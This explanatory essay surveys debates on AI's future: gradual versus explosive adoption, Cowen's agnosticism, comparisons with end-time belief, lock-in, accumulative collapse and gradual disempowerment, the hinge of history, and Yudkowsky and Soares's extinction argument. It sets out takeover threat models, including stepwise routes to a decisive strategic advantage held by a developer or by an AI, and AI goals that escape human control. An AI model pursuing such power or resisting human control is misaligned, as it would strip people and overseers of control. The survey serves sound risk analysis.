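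The delay had a lot to do with how factories were laid out. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them, and the whole shaft turned even if only one machine was in use. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and build lighter, single-story factories. These changes required new buildings and retrained workers, and owners whose steam engines still ran well had little reason to switch quickly.

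Steam was slower still. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam affected productivity only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, classify generative AI both as a general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity, and as an invention that helps people invent, like the microscope. They find this encouraging for productivity but expect the timing to depend on how quickly firms build AI into their work, which took a long time with earlier technologies. RAND likewise expects AI to need complementary investment and redesigned organisations before it brings its full benefits.

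Nobody could reorganise a factory around electric motors until someone had built the power stations, cables and motors, whereas an AI company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this removes one cause of delay. They think the change feels bigger than it is because people now have to decide at once whether to use each new ability, and mostly decide not to. The delay between 1899 and 1929 came partly from construction and partly from reorganisation, and the totals do not separate the two, so we can't tell from electrification alone how much time AI saves by skipping most of the construction.

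### How far AI use has spread

Early figures on AI use fit the gradual view. As Narayanan noted, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

A small rise in the share of users can be fast by historical standards. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, with small gains at both ends, so odds are a fairer measure of speed than percentage-point gains. In 1899, the odds that a unit of factory power came from an electric motor were about 1 to 19. They reached even around 1920, having doubled about every five years. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of firms using AI rose from 20% to 25% in a year. At that pace, the odds would double in about two and a half years, and the share would rise from 25% to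 50% in a little under four years.

A comparison of this kind would overstate AI adoption, because a firm can count as a user even if it only uses AI to draft letters, while the figures for motors measured capacity. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same criticism of other adoption figures. A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but that includes software that transcribes dictated notes. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took about another year to reach 200 million, once early adopters had tried it.

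Heavy use of AI need not produce equally large results. If programmers write three times as much code, somebody still has to decide what is worth building, test it and find customers, and customers have limited time to use new software. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the parts of a job that AI speeds up are seldom the ones that hold it back.

The best-known forecast that failed to account for this was in medicine. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

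Poor reliability may also slow adoption. In February 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published work with Stephan Rabanser on measuring the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably (listed in AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*). Suppose a job takes twenty steps, and an AI agent gets each step right 90% of the time. It will finish only 12% of jobs without an error, so a firm has to check everything. If the agent gets 99% of steps right, it finishes 82% of jobs without an error. But this is also a problem for the gradualist case, because a steady fall in the error rate can make a useless tool useful quite suddenly. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a similar change in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in February 2026, saying that coding agents basically did not work before December 2025 and basically did afterwards.

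The strongest evidence against gradual change is revenue growth. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. A reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argued that it underestimates how fast AI is spreading, since revenue has grown about as fast as any on record. The reader also cautioned that revenue can overstate use, because newer models produce more text for the same request, which raises the bill, and some subscribers hardly use what they pay for.

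Revenue of $20 billion a year is well under a tenth of one per cent of world output. That is compatible with both gradual change and a single break, because a new growth mode in Hanson's sense also begins as a tiny part of the economy. If the revenue tripled every year, it would pass $1.6 trillion in four years, but most products that grow this fast stop doing so long before they reach that size.

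### Can AI hurry its own adoption?

Critics have most reason to attack the second premise, that better AI does little to speed up adoption, and one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples counts against it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5 with a feature that picks the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. It rose because OpenAI had removed a choice that users were failing to make, not because users had learned anything.

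AI might remove larger obstacles in the same way. OpenAI already sends engineers to customers such as John Deere to fit its systems into their work, and if AI agents could do that job, far more firms could afford the help. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to offer something like a remote worker, who would join a firm as a new colleague does, a process every firm already knows. An agent that can read the manuals and use the existing software would need much less reorganisation than an electric motor did, and, unlike a motor, it could help plan the changes. New firms could also start out with AI doing most of the work and take customers from firms that are slow to change.

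Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many obstacles are not technical. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems this causes are obvious. An AI system could write an excellent modernisation plan, but legislators and agencies would still have to approve and fund it, and no start-up can set up a competing system. In some competitive fields, the gains also cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit can file ten times as many documents, the judge has more to read but neither side is more likely to win.

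This reply is convincing for hospitals and courts but much less so for software or advertising, where firms can change their methods without outside approval. AI will probably change some kinds of work within a few years and others over decades. The average change across the whole economy would then look gradual, even to people whose own occupation had changed abruptly.

AI research is one of the fields that adopts AI quickly. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published two weeks before *AI as Normal Technology*, describes an AI company using its own systems to build superintelligence largely inside the laboratory. This scenario requires only one early adopter, and AI companies are especially keen to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that self-improvement cannot overcome the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems. But they concede in a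 footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also think that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about most of the thesis rather than a few parts of it.

A slow spread would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. In *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, the Substack writer oliviahelens calls that inference a non sequitur, because effects that are gradual at first can still lead somewhere new. Farming, for example, took thousands of years to spread and still changed nearly everything. She grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but she thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. Narayanan and Kapoor do not really contest that gradual change can lead somewhere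 new. They decline to describe what comes after the advanced AI they foresee, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have predicted computers.

American companies and China's government are acting on different answers. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the companies were spending billions to reach artificial general intelligence first, while Xi Jinping wanted China's industry to be "strongly oriented toward applications". Reaching a new model a few months early matters little if AI's effects come mainly from adoption, but it could matter a great deal if a laboratory can use its lead to get further ahead.

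### Cowen's moving history

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) expects AI to bring radical change but does not think radical change is new. In his view, nearly all Americans alive today have lived in a bubble "outside of history", protected by their country's dominance and without experiencing any truly radical technology. He thinks AI will be such a technology and will return people to what he calls moving history, for which hardly anyone is prepared.

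Cowen's example is the printing press, which helped to bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions. He also connects it with the wars of religion and the spread of Lenin's and Hitler's writings. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw any of this, and Cowen thinks that nobody today can foresee where AI leads beyond the short term. He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely, including the one in which AI destroys humanity. He distrusts long arguments for that scenario because it is easier to describe destruction than to describe how a complicated society holds together. He adds that we cannot stand still, since the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, and concludes that we should go ahead while researchers work on making AI safe.

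Whether radical change is normal depends on how far back one looks. By Hanson's figures, the farming economy took about 900 years to double, so for most of the past ten thousand years people used much the same tools as their grandparents. Fast technological change has been usual only for the last two or three centuries. That period includes the past fifty years, when much of the world moved its work and social life onto computers, so it is strange to call those years a pause.

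The inference from uncertainty to a low probability of disaster has drawn more criticism. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the contributors to *AI 2027*, named it the safe uncertainty fallacy. Suppose there are a hundred possible futures, each with a probability of 1%. If humanity dies out in thirty of them, the chance of extinction is 30%. The risk depends on how many of the futures we cannot foresee are bad, and agnosticism is no basis for estimating that number. Cowen seems to assume that few are, because things went well on balance after fire and printing. People who fear AI argue that most would be bad once humans no longer hold power. Cowen is also not agnostic throughout. He predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, and hopes that it will prolong American dominance.

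In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner accepted that the future is very uncertain but drew the opposite lesson. Nobody knew how the Cold War would go either, and that was a reason to want reliable control of nuclear weapons. He wrote that developers had no convincing plan for controlling AI systems much more capable than people. People can check this claim about an engineering problem without predicting the next century, just as an engineer can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will affect world politics. Aschenbrenner thought the problem could be solved, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over twenty years.

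Aschenbrenner recalled that when Karnofsky argued in 2022 that advanced AI might come soon, Cowen replied that such forecasts made his head hurt. Aschenbrenner wrote that many of the people who had foreseen the rapid progress were now worried about control. Their record deserves some weight, but skill at forecasting technology may not carry over to forecasting society. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI systems proved eerily accurate, but that his predictions about their social effects mostly got the direction wrong, as Kokotajlo conceded. Cowen's agnosticism is therefore most persuasive as a response to detailed accounts of society in the 2040s, and is a weak response to warnings about systems that companies are about to release.

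### The likeness to end-time belief

Cowen thinks people argue themselves into expecting catastrophe, while other critics think people inherited the expectation from religion. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", after the belief that Christ will lift the faithful into heaven before the end of the world. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison at length in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that the writings of some roboticists and AI researchers share the main features of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: dissatisfaction with the present world, a new world about to replace it, and new bodies free of sickness and death.

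The two kinds of forecast are alike in that both tend to place the end within the lifetimes of the people who make them, and both offer ruin or deliverance, with little in between. The singularity also has a founding figure, von Neumann, whose words have been embellished over time. In Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan credits him with the idea of machines that improve their own design, but Ulam's account of the conversation mentions no such machines.

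A forecast with a familiar plot is easier to remember and pass on. It also gives those who accept it an important role, since they see themselves as living at the turning point of history. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) also attributes bold predictions about AI partly to vague core assumptions and partly to the temptation to profit from the turmoil around it. O'Reilly compares the singularity to a map that has guided investors and governments, possibly to the wrong place.

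If these explanations are right, the fact that many intelligent people expect a singularity is weaker evidence that one is coming. Suppose the chance that many would expect one is 80% if it is coming and 60% if it is not, because the story is so appealing. Learning that many do expect one then multiplies the odds by only 80/60, or about 1.3, so a person who began at 50% should move to 57%. But the explanations are no reason to go below 50%. Nuclear war also resembles an apocalypse story, and nuclear missiles are real. The explanations concern why people hold the belief, and an appealing belief can still be true.

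Sceptics' beliefs may have psychological explanations too. If Heilbroner was right that nearly everyone before the eighteenth century expected material life to stay as it was, the belief that nothing fundamental will change is at least as old as any prophecy, and the Industrial Revolution proved it wrong.

AI forecasts least resemble religious prophecy where they depend on things people can measure. A believer who relies on scripture can keep the belief whatever the economic statistics show. But the argument for an intelligence explosion fails if r for AI software stays below 1, and the argument for slow adoption would be hard to defend if hospitals and courts reorganised themselves around AI in two or three years. Some people on either side may reject such results, as followers of a failed prophecy often do when they choose a new date. Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023. A forecaster who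 now says 2030 may simply be choosing a new date or may have learned something from the progress since, and we can only tell by looking at the forecaster's reasons.

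## One decisive event or many

A single event can settle humanity's future only if nobody can reverse its results. Extinction meets that condition by definition. If people survive, an event can meet it in two ways: one system or group can get so far ahead that no rival ever catches up, or an early choice about power or values can become permanent, which writers on the subject call lock-in. The two often go together, because a ruler without rivals can more easily make choices permanent. But lock-in doesn't need a single ruler. A treaty that divided the other planets among today's governments could last just as long if each became strong enough to defend its share.

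### A lead that nobody can close

Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, one great enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. In *Superintelligence* he wrote that the first superintelligence "might well get" one, and that its goals would then determine how all the resources humanity could ever reach were used. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher MacAskill (2020) takes Bostrom as a leading example of someone who thinks one invention will fix the whole future. A holder who suppresses every rival creates what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The agency could be an AI, a dictator or an elected world government.

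Amadori and colleagues set out the steps by which a developer might get there:

1. Its AI takes over most of the work of AI research, so its progress depends mainly on how good its AI already is.
2. It therefore improves faster than its rivals, and even a small lead grows.
3. It uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that no other state can match.
4. It uses them, or threatens to, in order to shut down every other AI project, and nobody can challenge it again.

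If the developer can control its AI, the developer gets the advantage. Otherwise the AI does.

Whether a small lead matters depends on the speed of progress. Suppose two developers follow the same path two months apart. If AI doubles in ability every year, the leader's AI is only about 12% more capable, but if it doubles every week, the leader's is about 400 times as capable. In either case, the follower will have everything the leader has now in two months, and will catch up once progress slows near the limits of the hardware. The leader therefore has only a short time to turn its AI into power over its rivals. Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thought that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion.

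In 2026 one AI company could overtake another's public lead within about two months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in July, and by early September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had more than doubled it, though leading on one test does not necessarily mean leading overall. Anthropic once told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later generations. It is too early to judge that forecast. The real gap could be larger than public scores suggest, because a company that had automated its research would have good reason to keep its best model private.

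Rivals can also close a gap by copying. A trained model is a file, and a thief who obtains it needs only the chips to run it. Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one, helped by spies inside the American project. The Americans did not use their bombs to stop the Soviet programme. A large advantage can therefore lapse because its holder is unwilling to start a war. The comparison may understate the danger from AI, because a lead in AI may help a developer extend that lead, whereas having atomic bombs did not help the Americans invent better ones.

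Turning better AI into military dominance may also require a lot of industry, because drone swarms and missile defences need mines, factories and power stations. Aschenbrenner expected robot factories to make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, but somebody has to build those factories first, and rivals with satellites would probably see them going up. Cyberattacks need much less industry but may not be enough. If an attack disables 99% of a country's 300 nuclear warheads, the remaining three could still destroy three cities. A leading country that has to be almost certain of success may prefer to bargain. In Aschenbrenner's own plan, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other rivals a deal in which they accepted limits on AI and, in return, America left them alone and shared the benefits.

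A decisive strategic advantage therefore looks most likely if self-improvement is very fast, and the leader keeps its methods secret and is willing to use its lead. Even then, gaining the advantage might not settle who rules. Amadori and colleagues point out that the winning state might become unstable, and its generals, ministers and AI engineers could fight each other for control.

Past empires fell partly because rulers died, heirs quarrelled and officials changed sides. AI could remove some of these causes. Software does not age, and an AI police force could keep enforcing its founder's orders a thousand years after his death. This is the main reason to think lock-in could last much longer than any past regime. Still, the machines would have to apply those orders to situations the founder never imagined, so the orders could change a great deal in effect even if their wording stayed the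 same, as can happen with a constitution.

### Collapse by accumulation

The philosopher Toby Ord holds that an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that this view leaves out a second way AI could cause such a catastrophe. On her decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event that destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. On her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems society depends on, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which people cannot recover.

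She illustrates the second hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Fake videos have made it almost impossible to agree on facts. Criminals can take over millions of household devices and use them to attack power grids.

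Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. Governments cannot restore order because few people believe what they are told. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The two hypotheses differ on what would happen if somebody prevented the final event. If a single superintelligence is the whole danger, switching it off in time prevents the catastrophe. In the 2040 scenario, stopping the cyberattack might only postpone the collapse until a bank failure or an epidemic triggered it. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central control of advanced AI, like the control of nuclear materials, for decisive risks. For accumulative risks, she recommends many separate regulators who watch their own sectors and share what they find.

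The first of two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have often collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but it is poor evidence for a collapse without recovery, because most of those economies and supply chains recovered. The scenario is much more convincing about how a disaster might start than about why the survivors could not rebuild over the following centuries.

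The other objection is that nobody can track so many interacting problems. Kasirzadeh accepts that the model is complex but says the world is too, and proposes computer simulations and better monitoring. This research plan is sensible, but until someone carries it out, there is little basis for estimating the scenario's probability.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path to permanent disempowerment that needs neither a collapse nor an AI that wants power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

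1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy.
2. They also serve people because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and a population that mostly obeys the law willingly.
3. AI can take over this work, and firms and states that keep using humans will lose ground to competitors that don't.
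4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to look after them. Deliberate steering gets weaker too, because a strike has no force if nobody needs the strikers.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. A company that has grown rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence events, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

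Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and for more than a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, which most of them earn by working. Suppose that over some decades household spending doubles while the economy grows twentyfold, with most of the growth going into data centres and other projects of AI-run firms. People would be twice as well off, but their share of spending would have fallen from 70% to 7%, and most of what the economy produced would be for someone else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy, so that people can no longer afford basic necessities.

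For states, the closest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxing its citizens. Such states tend to be less responsive to their people, since they can pay off the elite and the army without needing citizens' money. AI could have the same effect on any government that taxed AI companies instead of workers. It could also replace soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, with autonomous drones that have no such reason to refuse.

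Culture depends on people in a similar way. A movement that ruins its followers usually loses them, which limits the harm it can do. This limit would not apply to ideas that AI systems pass to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality and called itself Sydney. Users and newspapers wrote about it, what they wrote became training data, and models from other companies can now easily fall into the same behaviour.

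A society can treat people well even when it doesn't need their labour. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, and that pensioners are safe partly because the laws are carried out by human officials and soldiers, many of whom have retired parents. Both replies are reasonable, but the examples suggest that strong institutions can outlast at least part of the need that created them.

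Another objection is that people will own the machines and live on the profits. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is good evidence that owners can lose influence during rapid growth, but much weaker evidence that they will starve, since many aristocratic families stayed comfortable.

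Different parts of society might keep one another in check. If wages disappear, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would move the problem instead of solving it. Citizens who once funded the state would depend on it for income, so they would lose economic power over the state and it would gain economic power over them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the most general objection, which is that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues all include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society moves towards disaster and hardly anyone resists. Jedlička thinks that people have always interpreted, resisted and redirected new technology, and that they may also react before it arrives, as savers can ruin a sound bank by expecting it to fail. He uses "social singularity" to mean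 a break in society caused by people's expectation of advanced AI, whatever the AI itself does.

He is right that the scenarios contain too little politics. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that competition will weaken it. A country that refuses to replace its workers may fall behind one that replaces them, so refusing works only if most countries agree to it. Timing is the harder problem, because people have the most power to resist while employers still need them, but the harm is easiest to see afterwards. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse only shortly before machines can do everything. Workers in that model would feel better off for most of the time when a strike could still succeed.

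The argument depends on how completely AI replaces people. Some economists expect a few essential tasks to resist automation for a long time. If they are right, the people who do those tasks will keep a great deal of bargaining power, so the tasks that delay explosive growth would also delay disempowerment.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents and no single defining event. If the loss of control became permanent, it would settle humanity's future as firmly as a coup by a superintelligence would, even though nobody could say on which day it happened.

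### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and that this will force people to make many separate decisions that are hard to reverse. They reject what they call the "all or nothing" view, which people who expect superintelligence often hold. On this view, everything depends on whether developers can make superintelligence share human goals, because humanity loses control for good if they fail and the AI solves everything else if they succeed.

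Their argument starts from how fast the world's research effort is growing. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total intellectual labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast. Suppose AI does as much research as all humans at the start of a year and ten times as much at the end. Total research effort would grow 5.5-fold in that year, while human effort growing at 5% a year would take about 35 years to grow as much.

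Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because ideas get harder to find and experiments take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than particle physics or drug development. But according to a summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on the forum LessWrong, very rapid progress would follow once AI could meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even without AI that improves itself, and even if computing power stopped growing in the near term.

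To show what this would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb explodes about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that with only twenty-four hours to decide, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

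If everything sped up equally, only the dates would change. The danger is that some things, such as human thought, elections and official procedures, would stay slow while the rest sped up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to living through the last century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Their list of ten challenges includes AI takeover, new weapons, seizure of power by the people who control AI, the rights of digital beings, the ownership of resources in space, and "unknown unknowns". If each of the ten independently had a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all of them would go well would be about 60%. The other 40% would not all be disasters, since some failures would be far less serious than others, but the calculation shows why solving the best-known problem might not be enough.

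MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people could leave some of the other nine to a superintelligence once they had one they could trust. But new weapons may come before trustworthy superintelligence, and some agreements are possible only early on. Rival countries might agree to share power while neither knows which will win, but the winner would have little reason to sign afterwards.

The order of events also matters, because a company or state that gained a decisive strategic advantage in the first year could make most of the later decisions alone. The many-challenges view is therefore most accurate if power stays divided for at least part of the decade. Even then, a few early decisions could matter much more than the rest because they determined who was allowed to make the others.

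### Is this the most influential time in history?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history" and that the next few centuries will be the most dangerous and decisive. MacAskill doubts that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He measures a time's influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then rather than investing them for later.

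His main argument is about the prior, the probability we should assign before looking at any evidence. He says we should start by treating ourselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is about 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles a small part of the galaxy and a trillion trillion people follow us, the chance falls to 1 in a million trillion.

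Evidence can raise a low prior by multiplying the odds. The multiplier, called the Bayes factor, is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million. By an estimate that MacAskill cites, a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, so it would take about fifteen such trials, all independent and pointing the same way. MacAskill thinks the case for a hinge of history consists of informal arguments and cannot be nearly that strong.

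He also finds the claim suspicious. If someone deals a supposedly shuffled pack in perfect order, one should suspect that it was never shuffled. Likewise, if an argument leads people to conclude that they live at the most important moment ever, the argument is more likely to be mistaken than the conclusion is to be true. Suppose that only one such argument in a thousand reaches this conclusion wrongly. With a prior of 1 in 100 million, false alarms would still outnumber true ones by about 100,000 to 1. People do make this mistake. Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin, told him that his chance to unite China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages", but the dynasty that followed lasted about fifteen years.

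However, people often have very strong evidence for things they can observe. A lottery winner overcomes a prior about as low in a minute by checking her numbers against the official results. We can also observe that we live early in history. Suppose there will be 100 trillion people, and that the million most influential all belong to the first 100 billion or so. Someone who learns that she is one of the first 100 billion should then raise her probability of being among the most influential a thousandfold, from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000. That probability is still low, and the calculation assumes that influence is concentrated early, which is part of what is in dispute.

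Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects to the prior itself. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity survives to fill a vast future, whereas Parfit thought our time was special because humanity might not survive it. If we knew we were at the hinge in MacAskill's sense, preventing extinction would not be urgent, because we would already know that humanity would not go extinct soon.

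One repair is to claim only that the expected number of future people is astronomical, but this changes the correct prior. Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or still to come. If N is known, the chance of being among the most influential million is 1/N. If N is uncertain, the chance is the average of 1/N over its possible values, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N.

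Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, and a 90% chance that there will be 100 trillion people. The average number of people is about 90 trillion, which would suggest a prior of 1 in 90 million. The correct calculation averages the priors for the two cases, which gives 0.1/7,700 plus a negligible amount, or about 1 in 77,000.

| Assumption about the future | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
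|---|---|---|
| A trillion trillion people are certain | 1 in a million trillion | About 110,000 trillion |
| 100 trillion people are certain | 1 in 100 million | About 11 million |
| 10% chance that this generation is the last, otherwise 100 trillion people | 1 in 77,000 | About 8,600 |

A Bayes factor of 8,600 is still very high for informal arguments to reach, since statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. Nearly all of the higher prior also comes from the case in which humanity dies out soon, where each person is more likely to be among the most influential because fewer people ever live. So Mogensen's correction supports Parfit's claim about danger much more than the claim that people alive today will shape a future of trillions.

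The low prior also counts more against a decisive event at any particular time than against one ever happening. If one ever happens, somebody has to live through it, but it could come in 2500. A forecaster who argues that it is coming now needs evidence about present technology, and the progress of AI is far better evidence than anything Li Si had.

MacAskill also argues that influence has grown with knowledge. Educated Europeans in 1600 did not know about the danger from asteroids, could have done nothing about it, and held moral beliefs that most people now reject. If knowledge keeps growing, people in the future will be able to do more good with the same resources than we can. They could also have more to spend, since money invested at 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. MacAskill concludes that altruists should generally invest their resources and pass them on.

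Mogensen replies that the line between spending and investing is unclear. On MacAskill's definition, someone who uses her time to recruit more altruists is investing, but he seems to count a person in 1600 who changes the values of the age as spending. The trend also covers only the good that people can do by spending. If the good they can do by investing has risen just as fast, the growth of influence is no reason to wait.

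The trend depends on later people being free to act on what they know. Under a locked-in world order, people in 2226 might understand science and ethics far better than we do and still be unable to change anything important.

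## Destruction: what it means and why it is predicted

Those who warn that AI could destroy humanity disagree about whether a locked-in order, in which people are still alive, would count as destruction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. Extinction means that no member of our species is alive. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the ability to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people lose all power to shape the future for good, though they may stay healthy and prosperous.

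Imagine a future with no people in it at all. In another, an AI keeps a thousand people alive in an enclosure and uses the rest of the planet for its own purposes. In another, eight billion people live in comfort but have no say in anything important, and never will again. The empty planet is extinction. The enclosure is not, because a thousand people are left, but it is both a collapse and a disempowerment. The comfortable world is only a disempowerment. (Humanity could also disappear by turning itself into something else, but people who predict destruction usually mean death.)

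The warnings of 2026 refer to different items on this list. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that AI "could kill all humans", according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Geoffrey Hinton used similar words in an interview. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke even more literally of "the last human drawing the last breath" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. But Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, and people might survive that. AI Impacts, which runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, asks about extinction and severe disempowerment together.

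| Forecast | Nobody is left | A thousand people kept alive | Everyone comfortable, nobody with a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and Hinton: AI kills all humans | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Soares: literally everyone dies | Counts | Does not count, though he would still call it terrible | Does not count |
| Christiano: catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Counts | Counts | Counts only if losing control is a catastrophe in itself |
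| AI Impacts' surveys: extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Counts | Counts | Depends on what the respondent finds severe |

The last two columns are inferred from the forecasters' wording, because none of them addressed these exact cases. The differences matter because evidence for one outcome can be poor evidence for another. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people are widely scattered and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. A disaster that killed billions and ended every government would still leave survivors, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors too.

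### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares predict the empty planet. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes an argument that one can reduce to four premises:

1. Developers will build superintelligence with methods that do not let them fix its goals.
2. Its goals will differ from ours.
3. Pursuing those goals will use up what humans need to live.
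4. Humans will be unable to stop it.

If all four are true, everyone dies. The book's title sounds certain, but on its website, in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare it to shouting a warning at a friend who is about to drink poison. The friend might survive through some medical miracle, but nobody would mention that while she was still holding the glass. The forecast is also conditional, because they think governments could prevent the deaths by stopping the race to build superintelligence.

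The premise about methods rests on how developers make modern AI. They do not write the system's aims by hand. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and engineers cannot yet read its aims from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that people grow AI systems rather than design them. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also summarises the book's claim that the goals developers specify in training will stop being the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself.

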